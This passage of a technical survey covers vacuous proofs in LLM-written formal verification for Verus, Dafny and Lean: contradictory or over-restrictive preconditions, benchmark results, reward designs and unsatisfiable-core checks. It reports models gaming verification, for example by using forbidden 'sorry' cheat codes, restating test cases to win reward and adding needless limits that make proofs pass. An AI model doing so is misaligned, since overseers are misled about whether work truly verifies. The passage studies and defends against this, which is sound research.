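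One of the published translations went wrong in an instructive way. The Dafny original computes a sequence R that starts at R(0) = 0. If R(n − 1) is greater than n, the next value is R(n − 1) − n, and otherwise it is R(n − 1) + n. The sequence begins 0, 1, 3, 6, 2, 7. The Verus translation has this contract:

```
    requires
        n < 100000,
        n * (n + 1) / 2 < usize::MAX,
    ensures
        r == n * (n + 1) / 2,
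```

`usize::MAX` is the largest value of the Rust type `usize`, which has 32 or 64 bits depending on the machine. The postcondition describes a different sequence, the sums 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, which matches R only up to n = 3. The translated code contains a loop that only counts to n, followed by the formula. Aggarwal and colleagues present the program as an example of what the system can translate.

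The preconditions suit the wrong formula better than they suit the original task. R adds n only when the previous value is at most n, so R(n) never exceeds 2n, and a `usize` can hold the result for every n up to half the type's maximum value. On a 64-bit machine, that limit is about nine billion billion. The clause with the formula reduces it to about six billion, and `n < 100000` then excludes nearly all of the remaining values. Fixing the postcondition would remove the reason for the formula clause, and `n < 100000` has no apparent reason.

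The model added two clauses, `j <= i32::MAX` and `j - i < 100000`, to a second translation, which searches a list between positions `i` and `j`. The first clause is there because the function returns the position as a signed 32-bit integer, so that −1 can mean "not found", and a larger position would not fit. The code does not depend on the second clause, which excludes every search over 100,000 elements or more. That clause may have been meant to prevent deep recursion, but the model also added it to a version that uses a loop.

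A proof with either clause would still look like a good one, and a judge told to overlook reasonable size limits will probably pass both. Programs with such limits can then become examples in later prompts. Nobody has measured whether the limits spread as `assume(false)` did.

### Preconditions that exclude nothing

The opposite kind of pointless clause is more harmless. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, introduce Verus with a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

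```
fn sum_to_n(n: nat) -> (result: nat)
    requires n >= 0,
    ensures result == n*(n+1)/2,
```

A `nat` is a natural number and can't be negative, so the precondition is always true and makes no proof easier. A filter that treats all "trivial" preconditions alike would group it with `requires false`, which excludes every input. In a postcondition, a tautology is harmful because any result satisfies it. A prompt in AlphaVerus shows a specification with both kinds of tautology, the harmless precondition `n >= 0` on an unsigned integer and the empty postcondition `result == result`.

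`sum_to_n` could not run as printed, because Verus allows `nat` only in specifications and proofs. If a programmer changed the type to `usize`, the sum could overflow, so the function would need a precondition that n(n + 1)/2 fits into the type. That precondition would be justified, since no code could return a larger sum in that type. AlphaVerus added almost exactly the same clause to its translation of R, where it excludes inputs that have a valid answer.

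EXVERUS repairs failed proofs using a legitimate method that can come close to precondition strengthening. When a proof step of the form "A implies C" fails, the system looks for a counterexample, a set of concrete values for which A is true and C is false. A model then changes the proof to "block" the counterexample, either by making C true for those values or by making A false.

Changing A so that it is false on a counterexample is safe when A is a loop invariant, because Verus then has to prove the stronger invariant too. If A were the precondition, Verus would assume the stronger condition inside the function without proving it. For example, the inputs 200 and 100 are a counterexample for the clumsy version of `average`, and `requires a + b <= 255` excludes them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the contract as given and directing their repair prompts at the proof.

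### Specifications for contest problems

AlphaVerus starts from existing Dafny contracts, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write Verus contracts from English descriptions. Its benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem states which inputs are allowed and what the program should print. The input and output types are fixed, and the model fills in two functions, one that decides whether an input is valid and one that decides whether an output is correct. The model doesn't write a solution, so it has no proof that it could make easier by changing the contract.

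Most of the evidence for judging the answers comes from the contest site. Its official tests consist of valid inputs with correct outputs. Participants can also "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input meant to break it. If the site rejects the hack because the input violates the problem's rules, the benchmark records the input as invalid. Otherwise it records the input as valid and labels the attacked program's output correct or wrong, following the site's verdict. Problems have on average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

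One example task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. A precondition that requires strictly increasing elements wrongly excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], and one that checks only the array's length wrongly admits [3, 2, 3].

To decide such cases, Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the given values. If the solver can't prove either, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature, `exec_spec`, so that this works for sets, maps and statements about several variables at once. Using both methods covers more specifications than only running them, as SpecRL does, or only using the solver, as Spec-Harness does.

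Each model worked as an agent with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Newer releases have since overtaken all six.

| Model | Specifications that passed every test | Valid-input acceptance | Invalid-input rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 35.0% | 32.9% |
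| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The last two columns are averages over the problems. Many specifications from the three open-weight models did not compile, which lowers their scores in both columns.

### Too strict or too permissive?

All six models do better on valid inputs than on invalid ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had a general habit of writing strict preconditions. The difference is small for Gemini, at 1.7 percentage points, and largest for GPT-5.3 Codex, at 8.4. The failures that Agarwal and colleagues describe are also evidence against such a habit, because in them models leave out a condition that the problem guarantees about its inputs.

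The benchmark's design accounts for some of this. Agents could test their drafts on three examples, all of them valid inputs or correct outputs. These examples could therefore expose a precondition that was too strict, but not one that was too permissive. The valid and invalid inputs also differ in difficulty, since the valid ones include every official test and the invalid ones come mainly from hacks. An overly strict clause that excludes only arrays with repeated elements, for example, may reject few of the 80 valid inputs.

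The absence of a proof probably matters more. One problem gives the lengths of some sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle, with a promise that such a choice exists. If a model leaves that promise out of the precondition, the contract admits sticks of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, for which no correct output exists, so no program can satisfy it. A model that also had to write verified code would find that the proof failed and have a reason to restore the promise. If the precondition were too strict instead, the proof would succeed and nothing would prompt a correction.

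This asymmetry would explain why permissive mistakes dominate in a benchmark without proofs, while the AlphaVerus translations, which had to verify, contain unnecessary limits. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it relies on only a few published translations. A permissive precondition can also be harmless. If a problem limits an array to 200,000 elements and the contract omits the limit, code that handles longer arrays will still verify, and the proof will cover more inputs than the problem requires.

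The difficulty of the problems does not fully explain why models wrote bad specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had ordinary code-generation results for 187 problems that have a unique correct output and for which GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python.

When asked to judge its own specifications, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test, or about a quarter. AlphaVerus relies on a similar judgement when it compares a translation with its Dafny source. Asking 32 times helps when a model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next, but does little against a mistake the model makes consistently.

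## Lean: contradictory hypotheses, unfinished proofs and axioms

Because a Lean proof spells out its steps, a short example can show exactly how a contradictory precondition makes a theorem provable.

### From precondition to hypothesis

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, uses a typical format for preconditions. In one task, the function `removeElement` deletes the element at position k of an array s. Its precondition, `removeElement_pre`, is `k < s.size`, which means that the position lies inside the array. The theorem that the function is correct takes `(h_precond : removeElement_pre s k)` as a hypothesis, so anyone who applies the theorem to a particular array and position must prove that the position is in range. The hypothesis serves the same purpose as a `requires` clause.

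Hypotheses can conflict just as `requires` clauses can. The function below should average two natural numbers but multiplies them instead, and Lean still accepts the theorem that it is correct:

```
def average (a b : Nat) : Nat := a * b

theorem average_spec (a b : Nat) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) :
    average a b = (a + b) / 2 :=
  False.elim (Nat.lt_irrefl a (Nat.lt_trans h₁ h₂))
```

The last line is the whole proof, and it reads from the inside out. `Nat.lt_trans` combines a < b and b < a into a < a. `Nat.lt_irrefl` states that no natural number is less than itself, so combining it with a < a proves `False`, a statement that can follow only from a contradiction. `False.elim` then uses that to prove whatever the theorem claims. `average` does not appear in the proof, and the same line would also prove that the function always returns 17.

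Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every finished proof, is right to accept this theorem. The theorem only makes a claim about numbers for which a < b and b < a, and no such numbers exist, so it has no counterexample. It also can't introduce a false fact about `average` into a consistent larger proof, because no such proof can establish both hypotheses. The harm comes when a reader takes Lean's acceptance of `average_spec` to mean that the function computes averages, or when a reward is based on that assumption.

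*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with a certain minimal period. The Lean translation got the minimality condition wrong, and its hypotheses implied that the word does not have period 0. This is a contradiction, because every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters. A model derived `False` from it and proved the theorem without any combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

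### Shortcuts that leave a trace

Lean also has counterparts to the assumption statements and trusted annotations of Dafny and Verus. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof of any statement, and `admit` does the same inside a proof. An `axiom` declaration assumes a statement without proof. `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling and running a test for it, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

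Lean treats a proof that uses `sorry` or `admit` as depending on a special axiom named `sorryAx`, and `native_decide` also adds an axiom. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the proof depends on, either directly or through its lemmas. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

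For `average_spec`, the command would list nothing beyond those three, because hypotheses are part of the theorem's statement and the command reports only what the proof assumes in addition. A prover could therefore remove an added axiom from the list by making it a hypothesis. This can be honest. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, takes some results from the literature as hypotheses of its Lean theorems. It warns that if one of these results is false as formalized, the main theorems hold vacuously. To reduce this risk, the researchers proved some of the results in Lean and removed them from the hypotheses.

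*Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists other faults that Lean accepts silently. A translation may drop a condition by replacing it with the hypothesis `True`. It may also define the central concept as `True`, which makes theorems about it trivial even though their statements look right.

By comparison, `sorry` is easy to catch. Ye and colleagues classified the failed proofs of four models, each of which could revise a proof up to 64 times. The prompt forbade `sorry`, but `sorry` and similar "cheat codes" accounted for 49% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 28% for o4-mini, 21% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evaluation rejects such proofs automatically, so they did not raise the models' scores.

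### How VERINA tests a precondition

VERINA requires models to write specifications from a plain-language description, in addition to code and proofs. It checks whether each generated precondition accepts every input that the reference precondition accepts and rejects every input that the reference rejects.

The evaluator first uses a language model to try to prove these relationships in Lean. In a trial on complete specifications, this succeeded for fewer than 4%, so nearly all the verdicts come from tests. A typical task has five valid inputs with correct outputs and twelve negative tests, each with either an invalid input or a wrong output. Lean evaluates the precondition on each test input. If it cannot, the evaluator tries up to 1,000 random values for any remaining variables, and if the result is still undecided, it records it as unknown.

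A precondition fails on a single wrong verdict, so the scores in the table are shares of attempts, whereas those in the Java study are shares of inputs. The table's scores date from 2025, and it includes six of the ten general-purpose models.

| Model | Did not compile | Admitted every valid test input | Excluded a valid one | Excluded every invalid test input | Admitted an invalid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
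| o4-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 82.1% | 10.7% |
| o3 | 6.2% | 88.7% | 1.6% | 82.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 4.5% | 86.6% | 1.7% | 87.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.9% | 84.4% | 2.3% | 84.5% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.7% | 81.4% | 1.5% | 79.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.3% | 70.7% | 1.1% | 69.1% | 3.5% |

Over-restrictive preconditions were rare. No model wrote preconditions that excluded a valid test input in more than 2.3% of its attempts. That figure includes contradictory preconditions, since they exclude every valid input. The unknown results, up to 8.5% of attempts, could include a few more such preconditions. All ten models more often wrote preconditions that admitted an invalid input.

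*Verus-SpecGym* found the same tendency, and in both benchmarks the model writes a specification without having to prove anything from it. VERINA's prompt also tells the model to make the precondition "as permissive as possible". Even in the combined task, where a model writes code, specification and proof, the proof must use the reference specification, so a narrow precondition would not make the proof easier.

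Ye and colleagues give an example of each kind of error, both from o4-mini. One task is to find the k most frequent numbers in a list, where k is guaranteed to be at most the number of distinct elements. The model wrote "less than" instead of "at most". This excludes the list [5] with k = 1, and allows only k = 0 for any list with one distinct element.

In the other task, the function receives two lists and finds, for each number in the first, the next greater number in the second. The description guarantees that neither list contains duplicates and that every element of the first also occurs in the second. The model's precondition was `True`, which admits every valid input but also the invalid pair [1, 1] and [1, 2], so it fails VERINA's second test. Such a precondition makes a proof harder, because the code has to satisfy the postcondition even on inputs it wasn't designed to handle.

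Newer results cover only whole specifications. In 2025 the best model, o3, got both the precondition and the postcondition right in 52.3% of attempts. In November 2026, *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 84.5% for the team's own 27-billion-parameter model. At least 84.5% of that model's preconditions must therefore have passed in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 42.1%, but 85.1% when the prompt included test cases, so many of its failures may have come from misunderstanding the descriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

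### AuXSpec's staged reward

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to write Lean specifications. The model receives a programming problem, its input constraints and some test cases. It writes the precondition as a function that Lean can run, called `isValidInput`, and the postcondition in two versions, one that states the condition declaratively and one that Lean can run. It must also copy the tests into the file as `#guard` commands, which cause an error if the expression after them is false. For a problem about lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2, two of these tests are:

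```
#guard isValidInput [0, 1, 2, 2]
#guard !(isValidInput [3])
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the second test passes only if the precondition excludes the list [3].

SpecRL's Dafny reward adds up points stage by stage. AuXSpec's reward instead depends on the first stage that an attempt fails, and an attempt that passes every stage earns 1. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in specification writing and repair over all of training.

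| Outcome | Reward | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed answer | 0 | 0.30% | 1.70% |
| Special treatment or copying of test cases | 0 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Repair task returned unchanged | 0 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Too few genuine tests | 0.1 | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| Does not compile, or uses a banned construct | 0.1 | 29.16% | 38.70% |
| Tests differ from the ones given | 0.1 | 0.96% | 0.68% |
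| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| Postcondition computes the answer instead of describing it | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| Rejected for overall quality | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
| Correct, but searches a list of candidates it builds itself | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| Passes every stage | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

Several of these rules prevent a model from earning credit it doesn't deserve. A line such as `#guard true` passes without testing anything, so a test counts only if it calls something the model has defined. Comparing the tests with the originals prevents a model from changing an expected result so that a wrong specification passes. A test that cannot run counts as a compilation failure, because otherwise it would earn the 0.2 given for a test that ran and failed. Without these rules, a model could also return a broken file unchanged and keep the credit for the stages that file had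 already passed.

Wang and colleagues count any use of the banned constructs (`sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` and `native_decide`) as a compilation failure, so the table cannot show how often the models tried them. They exempt only two theorems, whose proofs remain `sorry` throughout training. One states that the two versions of the postcondition agree on valid inputs, and the other states that an implementation is correct.

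Language models judge the later stages. When the 9B model was trained without these judges, it learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. Near the end of that run, 84.7% of its specifications passed the reward check, but only 20.0% passed the full evaluation.

### What the reward does about preconditions

The main protection against over-restrictive and contradictory preconditions is the set of valid test inputs, usually three per problem. A contradictory precondition excludes all of them, so it fails the test stage and scores 0.2. An over-restrictive one fails only if it excludes at least one, and the model's prompt includes these inputs. If `isValidInput` admitted only lists of up to ten elements, it would pass whenever the test lists were that short. The quality judge would not flag it either, because the judge's instructions say that input conditions belong in the precondition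 and do not ask for them to be checked.

One of the rules gives an attempt 0 if its precondition singles out a test value and excludes it. The rule presumably targets preconditions that are too permissive rather than over-restrictive ones, since excluding a valid test input would fail a test anyway. For instance, a model could write `input ≠ [3]` instead of requiring every element to be 0, 1 or 2. That precondition still allows other invalid inputs, but excluding `[3]` hides the fault from the test.

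The reward thus does not penalize many over-restrictive preconditions, but the model has little reason to write them. No reward depends on a proof, so the model gains nothing by excluding hard inputs. The errors that remained after training fit this explanation. Two experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and found ten errors, all of them preconditions that admitted inputs that violate the problem's constraints. Some omitted, for example, a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits or a limit on the allowed values. Wang and colleagues propose adding a judge that compares the precondition with the stated constraints.

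Faulty tests, however, can cause over-restrictive preconditions. When Wang and colleagues built their dataset, the preconditions for five of 3,037 problems failed only because they admitted a test input labelled invalid. Four of those inputs were actually valid, but the repair step narrowed all five preconditions, making four correct ones too strict. The pipeline could replace a test that a judge confirmed to be faulty, but the repair step never did so.

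After training, Wang and colleagues sampled one accepted specification per problem from each model and proved that the two versions of the postcondition agree for 99.2% of these specifications. Each theorem has `isValidInput input` as a hypothesis, so a contradictory precondition would make it vacuously true. The test inputs rule out a contradictory precondition, since a single input that passes `isValidInput` shows that the precondition can be met. They don't rule out a precondition so narrow that the two versions agree only on the few inputs it admits.

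### Trying to prove False

Mathematical theorems often come without test inputs. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early filter for such theorems. Xin and colleagues used a language model to translate 869,659 competition-style problems into Lean, but some of the translations had inconsistent hypotheses. To find them, they kept the hypotheses, replaced the conclusion with `False`, and had their model try to prove the new statement. If it succeeded, they discarded the original. This filter and another for quality left 712,073 statements.

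In their example, one hypothesis is that *every* complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Another is that tan θ = 2√3, and the conclusion is that θ = 5π/3. Setting z = 1 refutes the first hypothesis, because 1² is not −1, and the proof of `False` takes one short line. The conclusion also contradicts the second hypothesis, since tan(5π/3) = −√3. The theorem would therefore be false without the contradictory hypothesis, and Lean accepts a proof only because of it.

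If the model proves `False`, the hypotheses are certainly contradictory, because the kernel checks the proof. A failed attempt shows only that this model did not find a contradiction in the time it had. Suppose the hypotheses are that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, that n is greater than 2, and that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. They contradict each other, but proving `False` from them means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The 2024 model had 7 billion parameters and, with 64 attempts per problem, proved 46.3% of a standard set of competition problems. The filter also cannot find hypotheses that are merely too strict, since no contradiction follows from them.

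A vacuous statement that passed the filters could then enter the training data. Xin and colleagues searched for proofs of each statement and its negation simultaneously, stopped when either search succeeded, and trained the model on the result. This reduced the effort wasted on false statements, which made up at least 20% of those that passed the filters. But a conclusion and its negation both follow from contradictory hypotheses, so either search could succeed on a vacuous statement.

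More recent systems rely less on this search. VERINA and AuXSpec have valid test inputs, and any input that satisfies the precondition shows that it is not contradictory. In pure mathematics, a suitable example may be hard to construct. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* names some known spaces that could show its geometric hypotheses can be met, but the researchers have not constructed them in Lean.

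### Replacing the goal and dropping hypotheses

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, start from the finished proof instead. They replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement about which Lean knows nothing, and check whether the same proof still compiles. For `average_spec`, the test amounts to this:

```
example (Q : Prop) (a b : Nat) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) : Q :=
  False.elim (Nat.lt_irrefl a (Nat.lt_trans h₁ h₂))
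```

The theorem still compiles with an unknown Q as its conclusion, so the original proof did not depend on its conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. If `average` returned `(a + b) / 2` and the theorem had no hypotheses, the proof would be `rfl`, which shows that two sides are equal by definition and would fail for an unknown Q. The check does not have to search for a contradiction because the proof already contains one. For Dafny and Verus, an unsatisfiable core can give similar information about a solver's proof.

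The check can still miss a vacuous proof. If a proof expands the definition of `average` before deriving `False`, the first step fails on Q and the proof no longer compiles. The check also misses contradictory hypotheses when the proof does not use the contradiction.

Mei and Douglas introduced the check after a language model had missed a contradiction. They are translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. In a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, the hypothesis that a list of zeros was complete contradicted the hypothesis about how the list was ordered. A model translated the statement back into English, and a second model judged it faithful to the source. Only a review of the proof revealed the problem.

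Their full method combines this check with language-model judges and numerical tests. On 471 statements from their project, 4.8% of the statements it accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. But it also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5. These figures do not show how much the check for vacuous proofs contributes. The numerical tests are weak at detecting over-restrictive hypotheses, because they sample points from the domain in the Lean statement and may never reveal that this domain is too small.

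A tool described in *ProofPatch* (2026) looks for unnecessary hypotheses by dropping each one in turn and checking whether the theorem still holds. This could expose a precondition like the one for the Java method `changeCase`, which excluded digits although the proof did not need it to. But it would not expose `a + b <= 255` on the Rust average function that overflows, because the theorem is false without that clause.

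The tool also searches for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. These two checks flagged 47 statements in a labelled collection, only two of them wrongly. Flagging unnecessary hypotheses as well raised the total to 85, with ten wrong, mostly because a faithful statement contained a harmless redundant hypothesis. But the tool found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but had the wrong meaning, for instance because they covered an unintended domain. Only a comparison with the informal text could reveal such errors. In a separate set of artificial examples, the tool caught three of four vacuous statements.

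## Unsatisfiable cores: how Dafny and Verus can flag a vacuous proof

Mei and Douglas could recheck a Lean proof against an arbitrary goal because the proof exists as text. Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to a solver, so they have no such text to recheck. But the solver can list the statements it used, and a verifier can check whether the goal is among them.

### From "unsatisfiable" to a list of statements

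A verifier proves a goal by using a solver to check whether the assumptions and the negation of the goal can all be true together. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the goal is proved. Z3 and many other solvers can then also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these statements that is already contradictory.

For the version of `average` that requires both `a < b` and `b < a`, the query for the overflow check amounts to this:

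```
types:         0 <= a <= 255  and  0 <= b <= 255
clause 1:      a < b
clause 2:      b < a
negated goal:  a + b > 255
```

The two clauses contradict each other, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and can report just those two clauses as the core, without the negated goal. It would return the same result for any other goal, including a false one, so the proof is vacuous.

The narrowed version's only clause, `a + b <= 255`, is consistent with the types and contradicts only the negated goal. Every possible unsatisfiable core therefore contains both the clause and the negated goal, so the proof does use its goal.

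A goal can also be missing because execution never reaches it. Inside a branch, the verifier may assume the branch condition. If that condition conflicts with facts established earlier, the assumptions there are contradictory even though the precondition is fine.

A meaningless postcondition such as `ensures 0 <= 30`, which Re:Form's models learned to write, produces the opposite pattern. Its negation is false on its own, so the core can consist of the goal with no assumptions or lines of code.

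### A switch for every statement

A verifier usually combines a whole method into one large formula, and the solver cannot name parts of it without some help. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe how they added that help to Boogie, the intermediate language that Dafny uses. They give every statement L a Boolean variable v_L, which works like a switch, and build it into the rules for weakest preconditions:

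wp(assert_L A, Q) = (v_L ∧ A) ∧ Q

wp(assume_L A, Q) = (v_L ⟹ A) ⟹ Q

Here ∧ means "and". The query turns on every switch under its own name, and the core lists the switches that had to be on.

Turning off an assumption's switch makes v_L ⟹ A true for any A, so the assumption contributes nothing. If an assertion's switch is off, v_L ∧ A is false, so the assertion can't be proved at any point that execution can reach. So if the proof succeeds without an assertion's switch, `assert false` would have passed at the same place.

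For the contradictory `average`, call the switches for the two clauses v₁ and v₂, and those for the overflow check and the postcondition v₃ and v₄. The negated formula is

(v₁ ⟹ a < b) ∧ (v₂ ⟹ b < a) ∧ (not v₃, or a + b > 255, or not v₄, or m ≠ (a + b)/2)

Turning on v₁ and v₂ is enough to make this unsatisfiable. If only v₃ and v₄ are on, the inputs 200 and 100 satisfy it.

The idea behind the switches comes from model checking, a form of verification that explores the possible states of a system. Researchers there call part of a system "covered" if some change to it could make verification fail. They originally tested this by making changes and repeating the proof each time, whereas a core gives an approximate answer from a single run. Tomb and Joshi work out what it means when the core leaves out each kind of statement:

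| Missing from the core | Meaning |
|---|---|
| An assertion, postcondition or loop invariant that had to be proved | The proof of it is vacuous |
| A called method's precondition | The caller met it only vacuously |
| The method's own precondition, or an assumption statement | The proof does not need it |
| A called method's postcondition | This caller does not need it |
| An assignment or a call | The code is unreachable, or the specification does not constrain it |

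Such a list is useful only if the verifier traces each switch back to the programmer's own code. Nearly all of the roughly 700 lines that Tomb and Joshi added to Boogie do this tracing, and Dafny needed about 2,500 more lines.

### A search that returns an impossible index

When Dafny's developers announced the resulting warnings in 2023, their example was `Find`, the unimplemented search method mentioned earlier. It requires both bounds to be below the length of the list and ensures that the returned index i satisfies `start < i < end`. The example calls it to search for 43 in the list [42, 43] with bounds 0 and 1, then asserts that the element at the returned index is 42.

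After the call, Dafny assumes 0 < i and i < 1, and has to prove that i is a valid index and that the element there is 42. The two assumptions contradict each other, so the postcondition of `Find` can form the entire core, which then contains neither goal. The checks before the call, that 0 and 1 are below the length of the list, have consistent assumptions and cause no warning.

Tomb and Joshi use a variant in which `Find` also guarantees `xs[i] == x`. The caller searches for 47 and then asserts that the element found is 45, although the list contains neither number. Dafny prints two warnings that begin "proved using contradictory assumptions", one for the assertion and one for the index check. Both warnings point to the line with the assertion, so the programmer still has to trace the contradiction back to the contract.

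Correcting the bounds to `start <= i <= end` would not be enough in this variant. The contract would still guarantee that `Find` locates 47 in a list without a 47, so the assumptions after the call would still contradict each other. The contract also needs a precondition that x occurs between the bounds. Here a precondition that is too *permissive* makes the proof vacuous. Verifying a body for `Find` would expose the problem, but nobody has written one.

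### Dafny's two warnings

The option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` produces the warnings about `Find`. It can flag a contradictory precondition even on a method that nothing calls. Without it, Dafny would accept such a method without a warning, as OpenJML accepted Houdini's contracts for the Java benchmarks.

Another option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports preconditions and assumption statements that no proof needed. In Dafny's example, a binary search only has to keep its indices in bounds, so the option flags the precondition that the array be sorted. It also reports intermediate assertions that did not help prove anything later.

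Dafny does not warn about code that the specification leaves unconstrained, but it can list the statements the proof did not use in a log or highlight them in a copy of the source. For the same binary search, the log includes both return statements, because the method could return any number and still verify. The log would also reveal a method whose only postcondition is `0 <= 30`.

Some contradictions are intentional. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician assumes that it is one and derives a contradiction. In Dafny, the last assertion of such a proof holds only because its assumptions conflict, so it triggers the warning. According to Dafny's reference manual, the programmer can mark the conflict as intended by writing `assert {:contradiction} false;`, which silences the warning for that assertion.

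These warnings do not change the verdict. The output for `Find` still ends with "2 verified, 0 errors", so a training reward based on the error count would give full credit. A model could also add `{:contradiction}` itself, so an audit should reject the attribute wherever the original program lacked it. Dafny can extract this information only after it has verified a definition. The warnings would therefore probably not have helped when Ma and colleagues' model earned partial credit with a contradictory loop invariant, because the loop failed verification.

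### What the warnings found in four code bases

Tomb and Joshi ran both warnings on two cryptographic libraries from Amazon Web Services, a non-public project and Dafny's standard library. The four code bases contain 22,792 proof goals. Dafny gave 707 warnings, and the breakdown by kind accounts for 705 of them:

| Kind of warning | Encryption SDK | Material Providers Library | Non-public project | Standard library | Total |
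|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded precondition or assumption statement | 24 | 164 | 23 | 59 | 270 |
| Unneeded intermediate assertion | 11 | 30 | 25 | 201 | 267 |
| Explicit `assume false` | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Dead code | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own axioms | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Intended proof by contradiction | 2 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 31 |
| Run-time test of a proved fact | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
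| Impossible case in a proof or specification | 0 | 13 | 20 | 7 | 40 |

About three quarters of the warnings concern statements the proofs did not need. The other 168 involve contradictory assumptions or unreachable code, and 69 of those come from one fault in Dafny. Dafny adds background axioms to every query, for example about newly created objects in memory, and some axioms contradicted each other. Tomb and Joshi call this the most significant specification mistake they detected, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

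The 17 cases of `assume false` deliberately avoided difficult proofs, and the 31 proofs by contradiction were legitimate. Tomb and Joshi consider every other warning a sign of code or specifications that could be improved, usually by deleting something. They therefore say the warnings have no false positives, apart from intended contradictions and elements that a proof only partly uses.

None of the kinds in the table is a contradictory precondition. This is unsurprising in code whose methods call one another, because Dafny reports an error wherever a caller cannot meet a precondition. The absence of contradictory preconditions here gives little indication of what the warnings would reveal in single functions written by a model. The 270 unneeded preconditions and assumptions show that superfluous conditions are common in established code, but Tomb and Joshi do not report how many of them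 exclude inputs the method should handle.

Tomb and Joshi also compared the method with smoke testing, an older technique that inserts `assert false` at many points and reports each one that the verifier can prove. Smoke testing ran properly only on the non-public project, where it gave 2,897 warnings and took 11,000 seconds, compared with 78 warnings and 8,400 seconds for the other method. Its warnings referred to the generated Boogie code, and there were too many to classify.

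### The cost in time and failed proofs

According to the 2023 announcement, verification took about 30% longer. In the later measurements, total time rose by 20% for the standard library, 40% and 66% for the two cryptographic libraries, and 73% for the non-public project. A few very hard queries cause most of the increase. The median query took between 4% less and 6% more time, and without the slowest and fastest 1% of queries, the average time rose by 3% to 9%.

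The switches also raised the number of failed proofs from 6 to 28 across the four code bases, because they change the query and a solver can fail on a formula that is logically equivalent to one it can solve. When Tomb and Joshi repeated the runs five times with random changes to names, order and solver settings, failures rose from 18 to 85 on the non-public project and from 13 to 42 on the standard library.

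In a training pipeline, a proof lost in this way would look like a mistake by the model. Trainers could avoid this by running the verifier normally first and computing cores only for attempts that pass. If the second run failed, they would not learn whether the proof was vacuous, but they would not have to withdraw the reward.

### The proposal for Verus

Tomb and Joshi point out that any verifier based on weakest preconditions could adopt the method. A proposed change to Verus, pull request 2307 in the verus-lang repository, would add a check that also uses the solver's unsatisfiable core. The pull request was still open on 26 May 2026.

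Such a check could flag the fuel gauge example, in which the assumed contract of `gauge::level` guarantees a reading that is both at most 100 and above 200. After the call, those two clauses form an unsatisfiable core by themselves, without the goals of `average`. The warning would appear inside `average`, although the fault is in the declaration of `gauge::level`.

### Contradictions that a core can hide

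A core is minimal if removing any statement from it would remove the contradiction. Solvers do not guarantee minimal cores. For the contradictory `average`, the set of both clauses and the negated goal is also unsatisfiable, so a solver may return that set instead of the clauses alone. The goal then appears to have been used, so the verifier gives no warning.

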